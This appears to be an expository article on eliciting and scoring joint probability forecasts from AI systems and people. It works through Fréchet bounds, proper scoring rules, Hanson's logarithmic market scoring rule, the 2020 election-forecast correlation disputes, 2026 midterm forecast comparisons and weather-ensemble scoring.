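# Eliciting and scoring AI beliefs about many linked outcomes at once

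## Why separate probabilities do not add up to a joint belief

A joint forecast gives a probability to every combination of outcomes for a set of events. An election modeller needs one to work out a candidate's chance of winning the presidency, which depends on the odds in each state and on which states tend to vote the same way. A grid operator needs one to estimate the risk of calm, cold weather in several regions at once, and a bookmaker needs one to price a single bet on five matches. AI systems now make all these kinds of forecast. Eliciting a joint forecast means getting the system to state it in a usable form, and scoring it means grading it once the outcomes are known. Both are routine for single events but hard for many linked events, partly because the same single-event probabilities fit many different joint forecasts and partly because there are too many combined outcomes to list.

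"Belief" here means the probabilities that a system reports or acts on, with no claim about an inner life. Even this usage needs some evidence when the system is a language model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each of nine models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases, in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then fitted one hidden number per case, inferring it from some of the answers and checking how well it predicted the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. A single plainly stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power in the best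 models, and much less in weak ones.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for the opposite case, in which a model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probability. They found some such information on clinical diagnosis tasks, but little in the strongest models. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found a clearer mismatch between reports and actions. The choice probabilities a model stated for itself produced a different demand curve from the one its actual choices implied. The two studies of stated beliefs and decisions each dealt with one yes/no unknown at a time, so neither shows whether a model's beliefs about several events are consistent with each other.

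### Three states and two forecasts

Take three states and a party with a 0.6 chance of winning each. These are marginal probabilities: each concerns one event taken by itself.

Forecast A treats the states as independent, so the result in one gives no information about the others and the probabilities multiply. The party has a 0.6³ = 0.216 chance of winning all three states, a 0.4³ = 0.064 chance of winning none, and a 0.648 chance of winning a majority (two or three).

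Forecast B adds a national mood, which is good or bad with equal probability. If the mood is good, the party wins each state with probability 0.9, and if it is bad, with probability 0.3. Given the mood, the states are independent. Since 0.9 and 0.3 average to 0.6, the marginals are the same as in A. But the chance of winning all three states is ½(0.9³) + ½(0.3³) = 0.378, the chance of winning none is 0.172, and the chance of winning a majority drops to 0.594. A fair premium for insurance against losing every state would be almost three times as high under B as under A.

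The conditional probability of one event given a second is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the second. Under B, the party wins the first two states with probability 0.45 (the average of 0.81 and 0.09), so a win in the first raises its chance in the second to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Under A, that chance stays at 0.6. After two wins, the party's chance in the third state under B is 0.378/0.45 = 0.84. Multiplying these probabilities, 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, gives back 0.378, and the product must be the same whichever state comes first.

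Stated probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one joint distribution. A model can easily violate this requirement when asked for one conditional probability at a time. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They asked it how a randomly drawn member of a US survey panel had answered one question, given that person's answers to others, and multiplied the results into a distribution over complete sets of answers. Swapping the order of the last two questions changed this distribution in both of the three-question cases they tested, so Jev's probabilities were not coherent.

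Such a check needs no outcome data. Let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest amount of probability you have to move to turn one into the other. Whatever the true distribution is, at least one of the two is at least D/2 away from it.

### What the marginals leave open

If two events have marginal probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen satisfies

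$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p,q).$$

The right-hand side holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The left-hand side holds because two events whose probabilities sum to more than 1 must sometimes occur together. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates Maurice Fréchet's general theorem of 1951. Both limits can be reached, the upper one when the events overlap as much as possible and the lower one when they overlap as little as possible. For two states at 0.6, the range is 0.2 to 0.6, with A at 0.36 and B at 0.45.

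The gap widens with three states. The chance of winning all three can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and the chance of winning a majority can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The chance of a majority is 0.9 if the party wins exactly two states with probability 0.9, with each pair equally likely, and otherwise wins none. It is 0.4 if the party wins all three with probability 0.4 and otherwise wins exactly one, with each equally likely. Both arrangements give the party a 0.6 chance in every state. Such extremes can be found with a linear program, which chooses probabilities for the eight possible outcomes that match the three marginals. The method descends from a problem that George Boole posed in 1854. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses it to certify the reliability of whole pipelines of AI agents without assuming that their steps fail independently.

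Marginals alone generally do not determine a joint distribution because they fix too few of its free numbers. A joint distribution over three yes/no events has eight probabilities that sum to 1, so seven of them are free. The marginals fix three of these seven numbers. If the party also wins both states in any given pair with probability 0.45, as under B, the pairwise probabilities fix three more. The chance of winning all three states must then lie between 0.30 and 0.45, but one number is still free. For n events there are 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers, and the marginals fix n of them.

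In survey data, too, the share of people with each of two attributes doesn't determine the share with both. A simulation of household finances, for example, may need to know how many people have both credit-card debt and a car loan. In a 2019 survey that Wu and Xiao used, 56.4% of respondents had a retirement account and 30.0% had medical-bill debt. By the Fréchet bounds, the share with both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

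Quoted prices can also fall outside the bounds. Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, lists combos, which pay only if several events all happen. *ParlayMarket* (2026) reports a quote of 80 cents on the dollar for a combo of two events priced separately at 82 and 14 cents. Given those separate prices, the combo can't be worth more than 14 cents, however the two events are related.

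### Scoring one event and scoring the whole map

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and a poorly chosen rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 and reports r expects a score of 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r). This rises with r, so they do best by reporting 1 instead of 0.6. A rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses these definitions.

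Two such rules come up constantly. The Brier score, from 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. With a belief of 0.6 its expected value is 0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r², which is smallest at r = 0.6. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. (Many authors flip the sign and treat it as a penalty, among them Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, who trace it to I. J. Good in 1952.) That the log score is strictly proper takes two lines. Let pᵢ > 0 be the true belief in outcome i and rᵢ the report, and recall that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1:

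$$\sum_i p_i \ln r_i - \sum_i p_i \ln p_i = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

$$\le \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i}-1\right) = \sum_i r_i - \sum_i p_i = 0.$$

So no report beats the honest one, and a report ties with it only if every rᵢ equals pᵢ.

If the party wins all three states, A and B each get a Brier score of 0.16 and a log score of −0.51 in every state. They will tie in every election because these scores use only the marginals. The log score on the whole map separates them, giving A ln 0.216 = −1.53 and B ln 0.378 = −0.97.

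| States the party wins | Number of such maps | Probability of each, A | Probability of each, B | Log score, A | Log score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.378 | −1.53 | −0.97 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.144 | 0.072 | −1.94 | −2.63 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.096 | 0.078 | −2.34 | −2.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.172 | −2.75 | −1.76 |

A score can therefore be strictly proper for each state but only proper for the whole map, which means that many different joint forecasts can tie for best. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in a simpler setting. Squared error depends only on a forecast's mean, so every forecast with the right mean scores equally well, however wrong it is otherwise.

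The Brier score does distinguish the two forecasts when it is applied to whole maps, by adding up the squared gaps over all eight. If the party wins everywhere, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.45. But this method scales badly. With fifty independent states at 0.6, no map has a probability above 8 × 10⁻¹², so the whole-map Brier score differs from 1 only in the eleventh decimal place. The log score on the same maps ranges from about −26 to −46.

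The table also shows that one election is weak evidence about which forecast is better. When the states split, A scores better. If the mood story is true, B leads by 0.18 per election on average, and if the states are independent, A leads by about the same. Under the mood story, a single election's difference has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so it takes about 44 elections, or 176 years of presidential contests, for B's expected total lead to reach two standard deviations. Usually neither forecast is exactly right, and two proper scoring rules can then rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even unlimited data does not fix this.

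### Too many outcomes to list

The outcome space is the set of all complete ways the events can turn out. If either of two parties can win each state, three states have eight possible election maps, and fifty have 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A knockout tournament of 64 teams has 63 games and about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ possible brackets, and twenty items can finish in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. Asking a model for the probability of every fifty-state map would take 36 million years at one question per second, and storing the answers at eight bytes each would take nine petabytes. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) put the practical limit for an explicit table at around a billion outcomes, or thirty yes/no events. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but each additional yes/no event doubles the memory required.

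A belief about fifty states can still be short. Forecast B extends to any number of states with the same three numbers: the chance of a good mood, the party's chance per state when the mood is good, and its chance per state when the mood is bad. The report format needs to either use such structure or cover only part of the joint distribution.

Several ways of reporting a joint belief are in use. A system can list complete outcomes sampled from its joint forecast. Anyone can then count how often two states occur together, but the log score fails because any outcome missing from the list has an estimated probability of zero. The system can instead answer chosen questions about particular events, pairs or conditions, which takes little work but leaves the answers to all other questions to be guessed. It can fill in a tree that gives the probability of each branch conditional on the path leading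 to it. It can also supply a graph showing which events depend directly on which, with a small probability table for each event, as in a Bayesian network. Finally, many traders, human or artificial, can express their beliefs by buying and selling contracts, with the resulting prices serving as the report.

### A market maker that keeps a joint forecast

On an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller, and potential traders stay away from a market where nobody else is trading. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) describes this chicken-and-egg problem. If a few hundred traders are spread over 10¹⁵ maps, almost no two of them will want the same contract. The economist Robin Hanson's answer was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and always trades. His design keeps one current joint forecast, which anyone may change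 at any time. Once the outcome is known, each person who changed the forecast receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. With the log score, this is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR.

In practice traders buy shares. One share of an outcome pays one dollar if that outcome happens. Write q_i for the number of shares of outcome i sold so far, and b for a positive constant that the sponsor chooses. The market maker keeps the cost function

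$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_i e^{q_i/b},$$

and a trader whose purchase moves the share counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of the cost,

$$p_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i} = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

These prices are positive and sum to 1, so they form a joint distribution. A contract on a single state is a bundle of one share in every map where the party wins that state, and its price is the sum of those shares' prices. Every contract's price therefore stays consistent with the rest, unlike the price of the Kalshi combo.

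The link to the log score follows by taking the logarithm of the price: b ln p_i = q_i − C(q). If outcome i happens, a trader's profit is the payout on the new shares less the cost,

$$(q'_i - q_i) - \big(C(q') - C(q)\big) = b \ln p'_i - b \ln p_i.$$

Each trader therefore earns b times the amount by which their trade improved the log score, or loses b times the amount by which it worsened the score. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) notes that a risk-neutral trader who considers only the present trade does best by moving the prices to their own beliefs. The result is weaker for traders who plan ahead, for whom truthful trading is an equilibrium if their private information is independent given the true outcome.

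With b at 100 dollars, the three-state market starts with all eight maps priced at 0.125. One trader moves the prices to forecast A, and a second then moves them to forecast B. If the party wins all three states, the first trader earns 100 × ln(0.216/0.125), or 54.70 dollars. The second earns 55.96 dollars, which is 100 times the gap between the two forecasts' log scores, −0.97 and −1.53. If the party wins only two states, the second trader loses 69.31 dollars.

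In the sum of all traders' profits, the intermediate prices cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the move from the first forecast to the last. The sponsor loses the most when the final price of the true outcome is 1. If all N outcomes start at equal prices, that loss is b ln N. For n yes/no events, N is 2ⁿ, so the bound is b n ln 2, which is 208 dollars for three states and 3,466 for fifty. Fifty separate markets, one per state, would have the same bound. If the sponsor starts from an informed forecast, the joint market can cost less than separate markets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that its greatest expected cost is b times the entropy of the starting distribution (the average of −ln p), and the entropy of a joint distribution never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its marginals. Starting from forecast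 B, the joint market costs at most 184 dollars in expectation, against 202 for three single-state markets that start at 0.6.

The logarithmic rule has a second property that no other scoring rule shares when there are three or more outcomes. A bet on event X given event Y does not change the probability of Y. If a trader starts from forecast A and raises the party's chance of winning the second state, given a win in the first, from 0.6 to 0.75, the probability of winning the first state stays at 0.6. The probability of winning the second rises to 0.69. To express only a link between the states, the trader must also lower the chance of winning the second given a loss in the first to 0.375, which keeps the second state's overall probability at 0.6.

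The subsidy grows only in proportion to the number of events, but the work of computing a price can double with each added event. Pricing a single state in a fifty-state market means dividing a sum over half of all possible maps by a sum over all of them, which has about 10¹⁵ terms. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of market, but Chen and colleagues proved that exact LMSR pricing is intractable in general, even for bets as simple as which horse finishes in which position. Hanson pointed out in 2003 that if prices are approximate, a trader who finds a pattern in the errors can bet against them repeatedly, and the bound on the sponsor's loss no longer holds.

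## Election maps: simulated results and the links between states

Election forecasters often publish a joint forecast as a long list of simulated elections. For each simulation, the modeller starts with an expected result in every state, adds one random error shared by the whole country and separate errors for individual states, and records who wins each state. This is repeated tens of thousands of times. A candidate's chance of winning Pennsylvania given a win in New Jersey is then the share of simulations with a New Jersey win in which they also win Pennsylvania.

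In 2020 the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight posted a file of 40,000 simulated election maps, covering the fifty states, Washington, D.C., and the five congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska. Outsiders could use it to check links between states that FiveThirtyEight may never have looked at.

### Biden everywhere but New Jersey

Two statistical forecasts of the 2020 US presidential race had nearly opposite weaknesses. Nate Silver's team produced one for FiveThirtyEight, and Elliott Morris, Merlin Heidemanns and the statistician Andrew Gelman produced the other for The Economist. Both had Joe Biden well ahead of Donald Trump, but some of FiveThirtyEight's simulated maps looked absurd. In one, Biden won every state except New Jersey, where the forecast gave him a 99% chance. Trump won the presidency in only about 60% of the maps where he won California, although a Republican who carries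 California should be winning almost everywhere.

Gelman first guessed that FiveThirtyEight had given each state an independent error with wide tails, meaning that very large errors were fairly common. After a reader of his blog found the file of simulations, Gelman loaded it into the statistics program R and computed how the states' simulated results varied together (Gelman, 2020, *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*).

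| If Trump wins | His chance in | Is | If he loses there, it is | Correlation of his vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | 61% | 6% | 0.81 |
| New Jersey | Pennsylvania | 39% | 13% | 0.43 |
| New Jersey | Alaska | 58% | 80% | 0.03 |
| Washington | Mississippi | 31% | 90% | −0.42 |

The Wisconsin row looks sensible. In the last two rows, a Trump upset in a Democratic state lowers his chances in a Republican one. Sampling noise can't explain the drop. Trump won New Jersey in about 1% of the maps, or roughly 400, so the Alaska figure has an error of only two or three points.

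Independent wide-tailed errors explain part of the pattern. Suppose the national error and each state's own error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points. If a candidate beats expectations by 5 points in one state, the best guess is that they are 3.5 points ahead of expectations nationally. After a 15-point surprise, the best guess is 10.4 points. If each state has a 2% chance of a much larger shock, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best guess after a 5-point surprise is still 3.4 points. But after a 15-point surprise it is only 1.8, because a local shock is then about fourteen times as likely as an ordinary error to be the explanation. The correlation between two states falls only from 0.69 to 0.60, so a modeller who checks only correlations could easily miss the problem.

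New Jersey and Pennsylvania fit this description. Based on their overall correlation, if Trump did ten points better than expected in New Jersey, his expected share in Pennsylvania should have risen by about 4.3 points from 47%, enough to win the state. Yet he carried Pennsylvania in only 39% of the maps where he won New Jersey. The scatterplot shows the two states' results moving together near the middle but not at the extremes.

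Independent errors cannot make a correlation negative, however, and Gelman concluded that they were only part of the story. Many of the correlations between states were themselves too low. That could also account for the wide tails, if FiveThirtyEight had tuned the state errors to get a reasonable uncertainty for the country. If n states of equal size each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the national average is

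$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

For fifty states to give a national standard deviation of 3 points, each state's standard deviation (σ) must be 3.3 points if the correlation between states (ρ) is 0.8, and 5.4 points if it is 0.3. Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 therefore raises the chance of an upset from 0.1% to 3% for a candidate expected to lose a state by ten points. FiveThirtyEight's forecast gave Biden a 2 or 3% chance of winning Alabama, which Gelman thought was too high.

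Silver replied that the correlations came from microdata (detailed individual-level data), and that the Economist team tended to raise points that were "more debatable than wrong". Some readers of Gelman's blog sided with Silver. They argued that national swings are limited in size, so if Trump won California, something peculiar had probably happened there. Gelman answered that the uncertainty in the last weeks of a campaign comes from polling errors and late swings in opinion, and that large errors or swings should push most states the same way, however different their voters are. He acknowledged that polling errors can differ in sign between states, as they had in 2016.

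The readers' argument can explain why a New Jersey upset would leave Trump's chance in Alaska at 80%, but not why it would lower that chance to 58%. Such a drop would require Republican gains in New Jersey to go with losses in Alaska, as in a realignment of the parties, and a realignment that large in the final weeks of a campaign is hard to believe.

### Faults in the Economist's forecast

The Economist's model had high correlations between states and thin tails. A reader pointed out that Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of its 40,000 simulations and won the presidency in all 13,789. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events* (2020), Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman agreed that Biden would be unlikely to lose after winning Ohio, because the state leans Republican and a win there would correspond to about 56% of the national two-party vote. But they doubted that the chance should be as small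 as it was in the model. With no losses in 13,789 maps, the model's probability of a loss given an Ohio win is probably below 1 in 4,600. They advised anyone who wanted fatter tails to put them in the national error, so that a shocking result in one state would usually come with shocks elsewhere.

A larger fault appeared when the team fitted the model to the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. According to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* (2020), nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside the 95% intervals, about twice the expected share. The model implied odds of about 1 in 6,000 for each of three results. The misses went in both directions, so they partly cancelled in the national total, and the team couldn't blame them on one unusual year. The team had missed the problem because it had checked the national totals and the swing states but not places like Hawaii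 and Wyoming. A reader who reran the public code found a mistyped constant and reported worse calibration, though Morris maintained that the published figures were right.

Switching to a distribution with fatter tails improved the coverage slightly, but the team left the live forecast alone because the change would barely affect the national odds. Gelman reconsidered in *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020), by which time the model gave Biden a 95% chance of winning the Electoral College. A tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from Biden's expected share. That implies a 99.9% chance of winning the popular vote under a normal distribution and 98% under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, though the full model's forecast would have changed by less. He also found it suspicious that the intervals for rarely polled states such as Vermont were about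 as narrow as those for Florida. In South Dakota, The Economist gave Trump more than a 99% chance based on one state poll, national polls and past elections, while FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance.

In 2023 Gelman compared the FiveThirtyEight and Economist forecasts again, in *With the presidential election season coming up (not that it's ever ended)*. He still thought that FiveThirtyEight's way of adding adjustments to a polling average produced artifacts in the joint distribution. But he said its more directly empirical approach had no bias toward overconfidence, while the Economist's forecast did seem to have been overconfident.

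The election did little to settle the dispute over these conditional probabilities, because a conditional probability can only be scored when its condition happens. Trump lost New Jersey, Washington and California, and Biden lost Ohio, so none of the disputed conditions came true. The strangest conditional probabilities in a list of maps usually depend on conditions that almost never happen.

### A shared swing in 435 districts

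Congressional elections offer far more past results than presidential ones. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, used them to build a model in which the links between districts have an explicit source. Let v_it be the Democratic share of the two-party vote in district i in year t. The model works with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every forecast share between 0 and 1:

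$$\ln\frac{v_{it}}{1-v_{it}} = X_{it}\beta_t + \gamma_i + \eta_t + \omega_{it}.$$

The first term contains what a forecaster knows beforehand, such as the previous vote, whether an incumbent is running and whether the president's party faces a midterm. The district term γ_i captures what is persistently unusual about a district, such as the one in Minnesota where voters kept re-electing the Democrat Collin Peterson while backing Trump by about 30 points. The national swing η_t takes one value per election and moves all districts together. The last term, ω_it, is a fat-tailed surprise specific to one district in one election.

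For two different districts in the same year, the only random term in common is η_t. Given the known factors, their covariance is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_{it}, y_{jt}) = \operatorname{Var}(\eta_t) = \sigma_\eta^2 > 0,$$

where y is the log-odds on the left of the model. One parameter links all 94,395 pairs of House districts. Ebanks and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.2 for the national swing and 0.036 for the district term. In an evenly split district those come to about 5 points of vote share and 0.9 points. From this they conclude that national events matter more than five times as much as all the local campaigns together, which seems too strong, since much of what happens in a local campaign is a one-off surprise and belongs in ω.

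This model has its fat tails in the local errors, the opposite of what Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman recommended for presidential races. The difference makes sense because the same two candidates run everywhere in a presidential election, while the forecast for a single House race can be far off for reasons specific to that race. In 2006 the House majority leader, Tom DeLay, resigned after an indictment, too late for the Republicans to put another name on the ballot. The party lost by more than 8 points in a Texas district that DeLay had regularly won by 35.

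The data cover 14,710 district contests from 1954 to 2020. Ebanks and colleagues forecast 10,778 of them, leaving out the first election after each redrawing of the districts, and made each forecast without using the result being predicted. They compared their model with the standard one, which has independent, normally distributed errors. About one of these forecasts should have a result outside its 99.99% interval. The standard model had 61, twelve of them in 1958, and the new model had one.

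Those counts mostly test the tails for single districts. The vote in the median House seat is a better test of the links, because independent errors largely cancel across 435 districts and a national swing does not. The new model's intervals were therefore only about 1.4 times as wide as the standard model's for one district, but about 5 times as wide for aggregates like the median seat. The standard model's 95% intervals missed the median seat in 20 of 27 elections, while the new model's missed it in none. These results are good evidence against independence, but they don't settle whether the new intervals are somewhat too wide, because a perfectly calibrated model would also have no misses in 27 elections about a quarter of the time.

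### Joint forecasts of the 2026 midterms

In 2026 Ebanks, Katz and King turned the model into a public forecast called *ElectIt*. It starts with simulated elections based on conditions before the campaign. It then gives more weight to the simulations whose national vote agrees with national polls, which shifts the forecasts for all the districts at once. Finally, it adjusts those forecasts using district and state polls.

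Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the site's code. Ebanks (2026) recounts in *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch* that he first asked for a map on which visitors could click to give seats to one party and see that party's new chance of winning the House. This new chance is a conditional probability, and the map lets visitors explore the joint forecast. The statistical model produced the probabilities, so *ElectIt* is an example of an AI system programming a joint forecast rather than stating its own.

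The forecast gave Republicans about a 5% chance of keeping the House. It also included scenarios, such as one in which the national vote landed within half a point of the expected margin. That scenario had a 13% probability, and in it Democrats had an 83% chance of winning both chambers, with a median result of 239 House seats and 52 Senate seats. Even with the national vote almost fixed, local uncertainty left a 17% chance that Democrats would not win both.

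Democrats did win both, with 255 to 260 House seats according to Morris's *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). That is 16 to 21 seats above the median in the scenario where the polls were right. The scenario assumed that Democrats would get 54.1% of the national vote, and a bigger share would have brought more seats, so the gap does not necessarily mean the model failed. Ebanks and colleagues promised an evaluation once every race was decided, but four House races were still uncalled on 22 November, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Prediction Contest Update* (2026).

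Other 2026 forecasts also depended heavily on the links between races, because a polling error shared across states could decide the Senate majority. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris's election-day warning that Democrats would end up with 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in 2018 and 2022, and with 50, too few for a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years.

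The headline odds of a forecast can reveal little about how its outcomes are linked. In *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, Morris and Marriner (2026) gave Democrats a 99% chance of winning the House, 79% of winning the Senate and 79% of winning both. Together these numbers make a joint forecast for two events, but the third adds almost nothing, because with marginals of 99% and 79% the chance of winning both has to lie between 78% and 79%.

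Seat totals are more informative. *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections* (2026) compares market prices for single districts with prices for ranges of the total. If W_i is 1 when a party wins district i and 0 otherwise, the variance of its seat total S is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(W_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(W_i, W_j).$$

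If forty districts are each at even odds and their results are independent, the standard deviation of the seat total is 3.2 seats. A correlation of 0.2 between every two results raises it to 9.4. The market for seat totals implied a much wider spread than independent districts would, so its traders were accounting for links between districts that they could not express in the district markets.

The paper then models those links by giving every district a hidden score whose sign decides the winner, with the same correlation between any two scores. Each district's probability still matches the market's. However, the model links two neighbouring farm districts no more closely than a district in Maine and one in Arizona. A spread of seat totals can determine the average strength of the links, but many different patterns of links would produce the same spread.

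### One map from a language model

The language-model forecasts of the midterms were much less detailed. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) asked ten chatbots in October 2026 who would win the House and the Senate and how many governorships each party would hold, and insisted on a single answer. All ten picked the Democrats to win both chambers when they could read polls and betting markets, but six expected Republicans to keep the Senate when they could not. The AI vendor Opper had several older models answer the question in a roundtable where they could read each other's replies. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all settled on a Democratic House and, wrongly, a Republican Senate, and one reply attributed the agreement to the strength of the evidence "rather than groupthink".

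Ten such answers can't replace ten simulated maps, because each chatbot picked the outcome it rated most likely and had read much the same material. The spread of the answers is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the election was. A single most likely map also contains no information about how the states' results are linked. In the three-state example, a party sweep is the most likely map under both forecasts, although one gives it nearly twice the probability.

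Synthetic polls, which use artificial survey data in place of interviews, give a vote share for each race. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested them on 14 Senate races. The synthetic polls' typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells real surveys, so it had a stake in the result. Like separate probabilities, separate vote shares don't include the correlations between races, so a user who wants the chance of a Senate majority has to supply them.

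### Sixteen Senate races on one night

Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of people with strong records, compared its final odds in 16 Senate races with the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the market. These scores assume that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska, where the race was still undecided. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

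Sixteen races is a small sample. The lead of 0.015 per race is 0.24 in total, and the five races below, all of which Democrats won, account for about that much by themselves.

| Race | Democrat's chance, Good Judgment | Democrat's chance, Polymarket | Good Judgment's advantage in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
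| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

In all five races, Good Judgment was more optimistic about the Democrat than Polymarket was, so a good night for Democrats helped its score in each. If the swing had been slightly weaker and Democrats had lost Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina (the three closest of the five by these odds), with no other result changed, Polymarket would have finished ahead by about 0.004 per race. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether the national swing was larger than the market expected.

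A standard formula puts a number on this. If the score differences in n races all have the same variance, and any two have correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent races. Nobody has measured ρ for these differences, but with a value of 0.3, sixteen races are worth 2.9 independent ones. At 0.1 they are worth 6.4. Adding races from the same night hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3.

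Scoring the same race every day still tests the forecasts against only one result. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne, the site that published the 99% House forecast, beat Kalshi on all 95 days from August to the election, for both chambers. Its odds were more favourable to Democrats throughout, and Democrats won, so the 95 daily wins for each chamber all depend on one result. The final odds on House control were also scored against a single result. FiftyPlusOne got the best Brier score, 0.0003 against 0.0016 for Silver's new site, Silver Bulletin, because it was the most confident, and a forecast of 100% would have beaten both.

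With so little independent evidence, rankings depend on the choice of measure. Morris ranked FiftyPlusOne second overall across six measures, behind Silver Bulletin. A day later the New York Times ranked FiftyPlusOne first, as Morris announced in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026). The newspaper also found that prediction markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the race but did better near the end, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026).

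Scores designed for lists of scenarios, such as the energy and variogram scores used on weather forecasts, could grade a set of simulated maps as a whole, but each election provides only one real map to compare the set with. Ebanks and colleagues had more than ten thousand district results, but only 27 results for the median House seat, where the national swing matters most.

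## AI weather forecasts: scoring a set of sampled scenarios

AI systems issue joint forecasts more routinely for weather than in any other field. A flood forecaster needs the total rain over a river basin, which depends on whether storms hit every valley at once or only a few. Weather services therefore publish ensembles, which are sets of complete weather scenarios. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that issues 64 new scenarios for the whole globe every hour, each running fifteen days ahead. An ensemble has the same format as a list of simulated election maps, but the outcomes arrive every few hours instead of every few years.

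### Why the log score fails on samples

Any outcome missing from a list of sampled scenarios gets an estimated probability of zero, and when there are many possible outcomes, the real one is almost always missing. For example, if the favorite has an independent 0.6 chance of winning each of fifty states, 40,000 simulated election maps have at most a 3 in 10 million chance of including the actual result. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a perfect forecast would then get the worst possible logarithmic score. In weather forecasting, no scenario ever matches the outcome exactly, because temperatures and pressures are continuous.

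A forecaster can compute a log score by smoothing the samples into a probability density and taking the logarithm of the density at the observed outcome. But *Scoring rule nets* (2024) left the log score out of a comparison of forecasting methods because the result depended too much on how the smoothing was done. Gneiting and Raftery also point out that rainfall has a positive probability of being exactly zero, which an ordinary density can't express.

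### Three rules that need only samples

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades a forecast of one number. Let y be the outcome, and let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|,$$

and lower is better. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. By itself it would push forecasters to report a single value, the median of their belief, so the second term gives credit for spread. For a yes/no event with stated probability r, the formula gives (1 − r) − r(1 − r) = (1 − r)² if the event happens, which is the Brier score. For a quantity such as temperature, the CRPS equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold ("below 10 degrees", "below 11 degrees" and so on).

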